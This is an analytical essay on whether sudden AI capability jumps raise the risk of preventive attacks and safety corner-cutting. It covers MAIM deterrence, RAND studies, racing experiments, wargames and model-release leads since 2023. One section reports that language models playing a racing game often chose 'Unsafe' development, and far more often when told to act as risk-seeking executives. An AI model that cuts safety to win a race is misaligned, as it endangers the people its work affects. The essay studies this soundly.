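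A jump would change this kind of deterrence in two opposing ways. If progress is gradual, the leader can keep adding chips and training slightly larger models without giving its rival a clear occasion to act. A visible jump would provide that occasion, but it would also leave less time to begin with mild sabotage and wait for an answer, so the rival might feel it had to start with something much more destructive. MAIM therefore looks safest when progress is fast enough to alarm a rival but slow enough for both governments to talk, and a jump could easily fall outside that range.

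### RAND's estimates of the danger

Few researchers have studied preventive attacks over AI as systematically as Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the RAND study identifies four variables that affect the pressure to attack:

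- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including harsh demands once it is stronger

The simple model includes versions of the first three, as Δ, p and c. It assumes the fourth, because in the model the rising state always uses its new strength to demand more. A government that expected its rival to leave it alone would have much less reason to fight.

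Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. RAND's later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

The formula suggests one reason a monopolist might be more dangerous. Suppose a country already has AGI and would win a war with probability 0.95, at a cost of only 0.05. With δ at 0.9, it would fight to avoid a loss of just over 0.01 in a year, compared with 0.067 in the earlier example. A very strong state has more to gain from fighting, so its rival has less room to buy it off. Some American officers wanted to use their country's atomic lead for the same reason. But against a country with a secure nuclear force, the cost would be far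 higher and the temptation would largely disappear.

On this reasoning, a one-sided jump could be dangerous both before it happens, when the follower wants to stop it, and afterwards, when the leader wants to keep others from catching up. Burdette and Demelash consider the later danger greater. It can also arise even if nobody foresaw the jump.

The study's low overall estimate depends on what leaders believe. According to Clark, the study finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. Clark infers that slow adoption of AI by economies and armed forces would lower the risk, because leaders of a country that was behind would feel they still had time to catch up.

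Mazarr expects this kind of slow change, with superintelligence emerging through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, and many benefits taking years to arrive. He therefore thinks no single moment will allow one country to dominate. He notes that most reports on Chinese thinking find no sense of an approaching strategic defeat, but accepts that his conclusion could change if a single, profound threshold appeared. The model suggests that small steps are reassuring only if they are spread over enough time. If they all came within a year, a deal would be about as hard to reach as after one large jump.

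Mueller adds that China may not want to attack even if it expects to come second. It might let the United States do the expensive early work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. An attack would then destroy research China hoped to profit from. This strategy makes most sense if China can copy an advance quickly, and would look much riskier if a jump let the leader pull away faster than its rival could follow.

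### Whether faster progress could be safer

In the opening essay of the volume she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that moving quickly to AGI could reduce the danger. She thinks the riskiest time is the period before AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals can do or what would make them fight. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises. Shortening the period before AGI would leave fewer chances to miscalculate. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

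Her argument is about private information, but the case that a jump could provoke a preventive attack rests mainly on the commitment problem. Faster progress may shorten the time in which governments misjudge each other, but it also makes power shift more quickly. Perfect forecasts would not solve this problem, because a declining state could correctly predict that it was about to be at its rival's mercy. Delaney favours more transparency overall, but warns that a country that learned more about a rival's AI might become more worried and more willing to fight.

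Kreps also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through signs such as published test results and the amount of compute in use. A sudden jump may not produce such signs. For example, a better algorithm running on existing chips might not show up in any of them until the company released a model. The case for speed is therefore stronger for rapid progress that everyone can watch than for a sudden jump.

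Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues the opposite in the same volume, that rapid competition is itself destabilising. He thinks a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. He and Kreps both want outsiders to be able to check what AI developers are doing. Such checks would be useful however fast AI advances, but faster progress leaves less time to set them up.

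### Promises of restraint

One remedy for the commitment problem is to make promises more believable. Patell and Guest explore how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy a rival's independence, even if it could. They describe two obstacles. A punishment that seems severe today might do little to deter a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. The country's leaders or their aims might also change once domination became possible.

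Public promises alone would be weak, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country appeared to gain from it. Patell and Guest also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide how AI models behave, and changing who can authorise military action. What they call "foreclosure guarantees" would make domination very difficult or impossible. These are the most convincing in principle because they do not depend on anyone's good intentions, but the more powerful versions need technology that does not yet exist.

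They think restraint is more practical if adversaries have several doubts at once. Suppose China believes there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would gain one within the year if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to crush China. The chance that all three are true is one in eight. In the earlier example, with a loss of 0.4, an attack was worthwhile only if this chance was above one in six, so China would wait.

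A visible jump could upset this calculation. If it convinced China that a decisive advantage was possible and very close, only the doubt about American intentions would remain, and the chance of being crushed would rise from one in eight to one in two. Restraint alone would then have to bring that chance below one in six. Patell and Guest acknowledge that credible commitments are hardest to make when everyone is certain that the United States alone will obtain the new capabilities. Promises would need to be widely believed before a jump, because their audience would be much more frightened afterwards.

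### Making an attack less useful

Mazarr prefers a mixture of restraint and resilience, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". Under it, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other's progress closely, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and protect their societies against AI-enabled attacks.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts more weight on protection. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI. The plan does not try to win the race or slow it down. In the model, protecting data centres lowers the attacker's chance of success, p. If p falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the cost remains 0.2, the attacker tolerates a loss of 0.1 a year instead of 0.067.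 If p falls below 0.2, the attacker has nothing to gain from attacking.

Countermeasures reduce Δ instead, because a country that expects to be able to defend itself against a rival's new weapons has less to fear from them. Countermeasures would help even if the rival's AI programme could not be stopped.

Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM should want data centres to stay vulnerable, so that rivals can stop a dangerous project without a larger war. They might even oppose the strictest cybersecurity. A government can't fully protect its data centres and leave them vulnerable enough for MAIM to work. Moving them underground could also look like preparation for a race, and a rival might attack before the work was finished.

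Another weakness, Mueller points out, is that defences deter an attacker only if it has something to lose by attacking. Some attacks on AI, such as an untraceable cyberattack, put so little at risk that they are worth trying even with a small chance of success. Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden.

Frelinger and Mueller intend their strategy to work whatever course AI takes. A country can build spare data centres and protect its nuclear forces without knowing when a breakthrough will come, so these measures should withstand a surprise better than an agreement that relies on gradual progress. Countermeasures are more vulnerable to a jump, because engineers would have to design them against weapons nobody had yet seen.

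## Experiments and simulation games

Models of racing and preventive war rest on assumptions about how people react when a rival gains on them. Researchers can test some of these assumptions by paying volunteers to race each other, or by asking officials and experts to act out a crisis.

### Earlier contests in the laboratory

Gambling can make sense for a competitor who is behind. Suppose a player trails by one point with one turn left. A safe move adds two points, and a risky move has a 40% chance of adding four points and otherwise adds nothing. If the leader plays safe, the trailing player is sure to lose with the safe move but wins 40% of the time with the risky one, even though the risky move earns fewer points on average.

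*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews earlier laboratory tournaments and reports that people tend to take more risk when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize. But the effect varies with the rules of the contest and with whether a person has won or lost before.

Most of these contests don't resemble a technology race, in which competitors build up progress over many rounds. Daniel Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment came closer. Its results gave limited support to Harris and Vickers's predictions, which is some reason to doubt that a reset always intensifies racing.

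### Paying people to race

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, each participant played a company competing with one rival. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more that round. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

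Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

The table applies these rules to a nine-round race and gives one player's expected points.

| The player's choices | The rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
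|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe once | Always Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

A single Unsafe choice beats a rival that always plays Safe, because a half-step lead is enough to win. In the bottom row, the player loses the race but keeps all the points from each round. With a maximum risk of 90%, falling behind on purpose earns more points than tying with an equally reckless rival.

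The researchers recruited participants online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Before collecting the data, they registered predictions that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups.

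The rate was higher, 64%, in the group with a maximum risk of 10%. But the researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in rates was no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

### Whether falling behind made people reckless

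The finding in the study's title is exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it after their registered predictions had failed, so a new experiment needs to confirm it.

The clearest pattern was imitation. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with a coefficient of about 0.6 in the most detailed analysis. For a player who had just played Safe, that would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. In another analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers matched pairs at random, so a resemblance between the two players probably came from the race itself, but it may have begun earlier than the previous round.

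The evidence on falling behind is weaker. The next table shows how being one step further ahead would change a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, based on the coefficients from the most detailed analysis.

| Previous round | Chance of Unsafe when one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 54% |
| Both played Unsafe | 55% |

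Being ahead was associated with more caution only among people who had just played Safe. The 43% in the top row is barely significant (p = 0.048), and the underlying effect is no longer significant if the analysis excludes each player's first choice. In a simpler analysis that averages over all four situations, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

One explanation is that choosing Unsafe put people ahead. Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, which would hide any tendency of leaders to relax. The experiment didn't assign players' positions at random, so it can't separate the effect of being behind from the habits that put someone there.

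If falling behind does make people less careful, the reason may not be fear. In this experiment, a player who expects to lose has nothing to gain from playing Safe, because Safe earns less and losers cannot suffer a setback. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster harms everyone, so a follower would have more reason to be careful than these participants had.

The results also provide little evidence about a reset. Suppose both players have just played Safe and a jump wipes out a one-step lead. By the same coefficients, the old leader's chance of choosing Unsafe rises from 43% to 50%, but the old follower's falls from 57% to 50%, so the total stays the same. This happens because the analysis assumes that each step of lead has the same effect wherever the players stand. An analysis that tested Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that level races are the most dangerous would have to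 examine whether both players cut safety when the gap is small.

Small stakes are another limitation, and it is hard to tell which way they bias the result. Someone playing for £2 may gamble more freely than the head of a company with billions invested. But winning also matters much less to the £2 player, so the pressure to cut corners could be far stronger in a real race.

### Language models in the same race

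In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models. If models played as people do, researchers could run thousands of races cheaply and vary the conditions at will.

The language models played differently from people. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. The three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but about half of its games fitted none of the common patterns of play.

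People's play also varied much more than the models' did. An algorithm that groups similar games found eleven patterns, and the human games included all eleven. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. In both of Claude's patterns, the two companies began by playing Safe.

The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 chose next, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the companies. A simulation of a reset could therefore come out differently depending on which model the researchers used.

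Instructions changed the results even more. When the researchers told a model that its company's executive was at the risk-seeking end of a six-level scale instead of the cautious end, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A designer who writes a risk-seeking character into the instructions therefore largely determines the outcome. Among human players, measured risk tolerance had almost no relation to how they played.

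Some models may also fail to keep track of the race. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Much stronger models would probably do better, but a sensible-looking choice doesn't prove that a model has tracked who is ahead.

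In races with three to five companies, the effect of a company's position reversed when the instructions changed. When the instructions described no executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When they described a risk-seeking executive, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading or tied. Pham and colleagues suspect that the second result arises because reckless companies become leaders. This is also a plausible explanation for the mixed results in people.

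### Intelligence Rising

Simulation games allow richer decisions than controlled experiments, but with less control. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Tencent, during the development of advanced AI. Its designers want to explore possible futures and make players more aware of catastrophic risks. The second aim matters when judging the results, because a game built to teach the dangers of racing is likely to include many opportunities to race.

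The organisers collected reports of recurring patterns from the people who had run 43 games over four years. Espionage, cyberattacks and races between the technology companies were common. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time, leaving no single winner. This is some evidence that one breakthrough need not produce a lasting monopoly, but this outcome may owe as much to the game's rules for spying and research as to the players' choices.

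These games include large advances in AI, so players have had to respond to something like a jump. But the organisers described what tended to happen across many different games. They did not compare games with a sudden advance to games in which the same capabilities arrived gradually, so the competitive setting alone may have caused the races.

### RAND's exercises with a sudden threshold

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a crisis centred on a sudden AI advance. Participants advise the US president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. According to Rich Girven, the team ran 52 two-hour sessions within about a year, using nine scenarios. The players, who included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, spent more than 1,400 hours on the games in total, which implies about 13 people per session.

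*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a project to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company reported crossing a performance threshold that it said was AGI, and asked for government support.

The players disagreed about what this meant, so they gave different advice. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to reach it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their views on how large and lasting the advantage would be also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to give up some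 of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

This supports the argument, made by Burdette and Demelash among others, that leaders' expectations matter as much as the technology. It also suggests that a jump could lead to corner-cutting inside a government, because officials who believe they have little time may not check whether the company's claim is true. Participants in these exercises badly wanted a quick way to do so.

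The exercises can't show that the jump caused the aggressive advice. Every run included both the Chinese project and the American threshold, so there was no comparison group without the jump. All the participants advised the American side, while China's moves came from the script. A real Chinese government might have negotiated, attacked or ignored the news. Girven says the goal is preparedness, not prediction, and the exercises are better suited to preparedness.

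Experts bring knowledge that paid volunteers lack, but they are still playing a role. An official may be more willing to recommend sabotage in a two-hour exercise than in a real crisis, because they won't be held responsible for any casualties. The same official might also hold back in front of colleagues and propose something bolder in a real emergency.

### What happened when one side got new weapons

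Two other games come closer to simulating a one-sided jump, and in neither did players simply rush to escalate or copy the leader. The Atlantic Council's *Competitive Strategy Insights from Wargames Report* (2020) describes the first, in which the United States invested in new military technology while specialists played China and Russia. The specialists mostly did not try to match the technology, and instead spent money on proxy forces, cyber operations, propaganda and, in China's case, its overseas infrastructure programme. A rival has less reason to race if it thinks it can offset an advance more cheaply.

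The second game, which its organisers describe in War on the Rocks, used AI players. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, went through a crisis over a disputed border and avoided war. The organisers had expected more escalation, so they gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons and ran the game again. The two states avoided war again, this time without the demonstration nuclear tests seen in the first run.

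Next the organisers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. The new objective makes the game livelier, but any escalation that followed would be due more to that objective than to the weapons. The second game was run only once, with AI players, whose behaviour can change greatly with their instructions, and the new weapons shifted the balance only slightly. The game is therefore weak evidence that a modest one-sided advantage need not lead to war, and it provides no evidence about the effects of a decisive advantage.

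### A test that would vary the jump

None of these studies compares otherwise identical races with and without a sudden jump. A modest change to Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment would do so. The computer would first give one player a lead at random, which would separate the effect of position from the habits of the player. After the fifth round, it would assign each pair to one of four groups:

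- Nothing changes.
- Both players' earlier progress loses most of its value at once, which nearly closes the gap.
- The gap closes by the same amount, but gradually over the next five rounds.
- The leader suddenly gains several steps.

To keep the comparison fair, every race would need to last at least ten rounds. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether suddenness itself matters or only the size of the gap. Half the pairs in each group could learn in advance that a change was possible, to test whether players act differently when they expect a jump.

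Players would also need a separate choice for each kind of behaviour. They could pay to move faster without adding risk, which would measure racing, or cut safety, which would measure corner-cutting. They could also pay to destroy some of the rival's progress. Before each round, they would estimate how likely the rival was to attack them, so that the researchers could distinguish fear of attack from a wish to exploit an advantage. A setback would cost both players their earnings, as a catastrophe would in most models of an AI race.

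The researchers would need about 175 pairs in each group, or 1,400 people in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. Paying each person £7, the maximum in the original experiment, would cost a little under £10,000. Testing the effect of advance warning within each group with the same precision would double the number of people and the cost.

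The same comparison is possible with experts, but it needs many more runs than RAND held of Two Moonshots. Suppose three groups faced a sudden threshold and three others saw the same capability arrive slowly. Even if all three groups facing the sudden threshold recommended escalation and none of the others did, the split could be due to chance. If exactly three of the six groups would have recommended escalation either way, this split would occur one time in twenty. Researchers have already run nuclear crisis games with more than a hundred teams, changing only the cyber weapons and weaknesses on each side, so a larger study of AI jumps is feasible.

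## How leads and safety practice changed after AI jumps since 2023

Model releases since 2023 show which AI company was ahead and for how long. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no other company had a model that scored as well for almost a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. A rival matched it in about four months.

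### How long rivals took to catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table uses Epoch's scores and release dates to count the days until another company released a model that scored at least as high.

| OpenAI model | Score | First rival to reach that score | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
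| o1-preview (September 2024) | 135.8 | DeepSeek's R1 | 130 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 155.1 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.7 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

The exact number of days in each lead means little, because small differences in score can change it a lot. GPT-4's true score could plausibly lie between 121 and 130. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days, and counting that as a match would cut o3's lead by more than half. Still, none of the later leads in the table lasted as long as GPT-4's.

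Companies outside the leading group took longer to match GPT-4's score. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B became the first open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) to do so in July 2024, after 16 months. The first Chinese model to do so, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, took 18 months. A later open-weight Qwen model took only seven months to match o1's score.

Followers catch up faster partly because scores now rise faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning, and by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived. A six-point gap takes a year to close at the first rate and about five months at the second. Followers also save time when they know that a method works. OpenAI hid most of o1-preview's reasoning from users, but every competitor could see from its test results that this kind of training was worth trying.

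The first reasoning models were a small jump by AI Impacts' formula. The better of the two that OpenAI released that September beat Anthropic's twelve-week-old record by 6.6 points, which put it ten or eleven months ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years, but ten months is a long time in an industry where the follower is often about four months behind. OpenAI took back the record from Anthropic, which had led by only about one point.

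GPT-4 was probably a larger jump, though Epoch AI's list starts too late to show an earlier trend. GPT-4 scored 13 points more than the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released three months later, which is more than two years of progress at 6 points a year.

### DeepSeek R1 as a supposed reset

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. DeepSeek's paper reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a well-known American mathematics contest, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. The Epoch index, which covers more kinds of work, places R1 four points above o1-preview, the model that had opened the lead. It places R1 three points below the leader, o1, a difference of two or three months of progress.

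The alarm was mostly about cost. DeepSeek put the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, at $5.6 million, and later said that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. The first figure assumes that DeepSeek rented its chips at $2 an hour, and leaves out earlier research and experiments. It is a fair measure of the method's efficiency, but it doesn't reliably show what a new competitor would have to spend. DeepSeek also charged users about $2 for the same amount of output that cost $60 from o1.

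On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, at the time the largest one-day loss of any company. Investors' reasoning was much like the reset formula. If a good model needs few chips, then a big stock of chips is worth less and gives the United States less of a lead. The timing was odd, because DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month earlier. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and as with Sputnik, people reacted as if the follower could do more than it could.

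R1 did not reset the American lead, at least not in compute, because American companies could use R1's methods on their own, much larger stock of chips. Nvidia's shares were at a new record by the end of June 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By their figures, 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

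A few months after R1, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, and argued that the American advantage in chips would matter more for the economy and for technological leadership. No Chinese model has yet held the record on Epoch's index, so the prediction about models was too bold. The argument about chips has held up better. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

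R1 prompted only some of the government actions that followed its release. President Donald Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Italy's data protection authority blocked the DeepSeek app within days, and Taiwan and Australia banned it from government devices. These restrictions were clearly responses to R1, but they dealt with privacy and security more than with the balance of power. Trump also announced the $500 billion Stargate data centre project one day after R1's release, but its backers must have planned it well before.

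A third case is harder to classify. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Officials had discussed such a limit before R1 existed, so R1 may have strengthened an existing argument for it.

### Kimi K3 and the current Chinese lag

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI caused similar alarm by releasing its model Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that some analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that Chinese advances had put more pressure on American companies and left the United States facing a choice about the direction of its AI policy.

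Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the Epoch index, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed 133 days earlier. It did much worse on hacking tasks, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The British and American government institutes that test AI ran these tasks and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

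Estimates of the lag depend on the measure and on which models one compares.

- Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.
- A report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
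- In late October 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world and three points behind the best American model, according to a Korean newspaper report by 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*.

Epoch AI's maximum gap of 14 months is shorter than the 18 months Alibaba took to pass GPT-4. This is most likely because Epoch AI measures how much earlier an American model had reached the level of each new Chinese model, including Chinese models that fell slightly short of GPT-4.

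R1 and Kimi K3 did not reset the American lead, but together they suggest that Chinese companies now stay within several months of American ones. A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but users had not yet received.

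### Changes at the top in autumn 2026

Between late September and mid-November 2026, three American companies took turns near the top of the rankings. The table combines Epoch AI's index with one from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 30 September | Google's Gemini 4 Argon equals OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis) |
| 28 October | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place (Artificial Analysis) |
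| 9 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 sets a record of 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI) |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties Fable 5.2 (Epoch AI) and takes second place (Artificial Analysis) |
| 18 November | Google's Gemini 4 Neon comes third (Artificial Analysis) |

Google had been far behind. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon 53 points, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash line. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google in the lead, although only selected users could try Carbon. The model kept first place for less than three weeks. When Artificial Analysis published *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google had released four models in seven weeks and was third.

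Fable 5.2 comes closest to a jump. Bogaart and colleagues say that it beat the trend for reasoning models, and a rough extrapolation from the record in June puts it about five months ahead. They warn that it is a single data point. If it was a jump, it gave Anthropic a clear lead on the index for only eight days. OpenAI cannot have trained GPT-6.2 Astra in that time, so the model must have been well advanced when Fable 5.2 came out. Outsiders saw a brief lead, but Anthropic may never have been far ahead of OpenAI internally.

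Who leads also depends on the skills measured. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model holds the record in mathematics, with a score of 170, but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software, 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but also finds it weak at software engineering. On a test of office work, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Gemini 4 Carbon the same week Carbon took first place overall.

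These leads also seem small compared with what the models still can't do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's offices, and none met the standard for an employee. A lead of a few points on an index is unlikely to give a company, let alone a country, anything close to a decisive strategic advantage.

Rivals seem to speed up when they lose first place. In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, news organisations reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" and told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which slightly outscored Gemini 3 Pro, 23 days after Google's release. Gemini 3 Pro was hardly a jump, since it was only about one month ahead of the trend. OpenAI raced because Google had taken the lead, which had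 required only ordinary progress.

### Two proofs on one day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

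Pure chance is a poor explanation for the shared date, and other explanations fit better. If each company had been equally likely to publish on any day in the same six months, the probability of a shared day would have been about 1 in 180. With twenty famous problems, the probability of at least one such coincidence would rise to about 1 in 10, which is not negligible.

One possible explanation is that the two companies reach the same point at about the same time because they read the same research, use similar methods and enormous amounts of compute, and test their models on the same famous problems. This could explain why their proofs came in the same season, but probably not why they came on the same day.

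The second company may also have been holding a finished result and published it when its rival did. Charles Darwin did something similar in 1858, when a letter from Alfred Russel Wallace prompted him to make public a theory of natural selection he had worked on for about twenty years. If so, the shared date reflects how companies time their announcements, and the evidence of parity is that OpenAI had a proof ready. Copying is possible in principle, since rewriting a proof is much easier than finding one. Comparing the steps of the two proofs would help settle whether that happened, because people who work separately rarely take the same route.

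A second case suggests more clearly that rival companies can have similar capabilities without the public knowing. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies therefore had unreleased models with a capability that no public model was known to have. They chose the announcement date together, so it doesn't show when each company reached that capability.

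These two companies could be level with each other and still be far ahead of everyone else. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic has mentioned an internal model that scores 186.3 on Anthropic's own index, while the best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. A commenter replied that this was on trend. Even so, rivals who judge by public releases would underestimate Anthropic.

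The encryption finding is also the best recent evidence on fear of attack. It could make part of every country's installed encryption less valuable, and the companies told the American government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. These responses to the jump were all defensive. Foreign governments may now worry that the United States can read their secrets, but they have had hardly any time to respond.

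### Shorter testing and escape clauses

The clearest and oldest report of a company relaxing its precautions because of a rival's advance concerns Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Google's management declared a "code red", and in January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google proposed to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews of new products. Google gave the competition as its reason in the documents. But the model behind ChatGPT was only a modest improvement on one that OpenAI had already been selling, so the jump was in public attention rather than capability.

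OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. OpenAI was far ahead of its competitors at the time, and models of racing would predict that a leader in that position would be careful.

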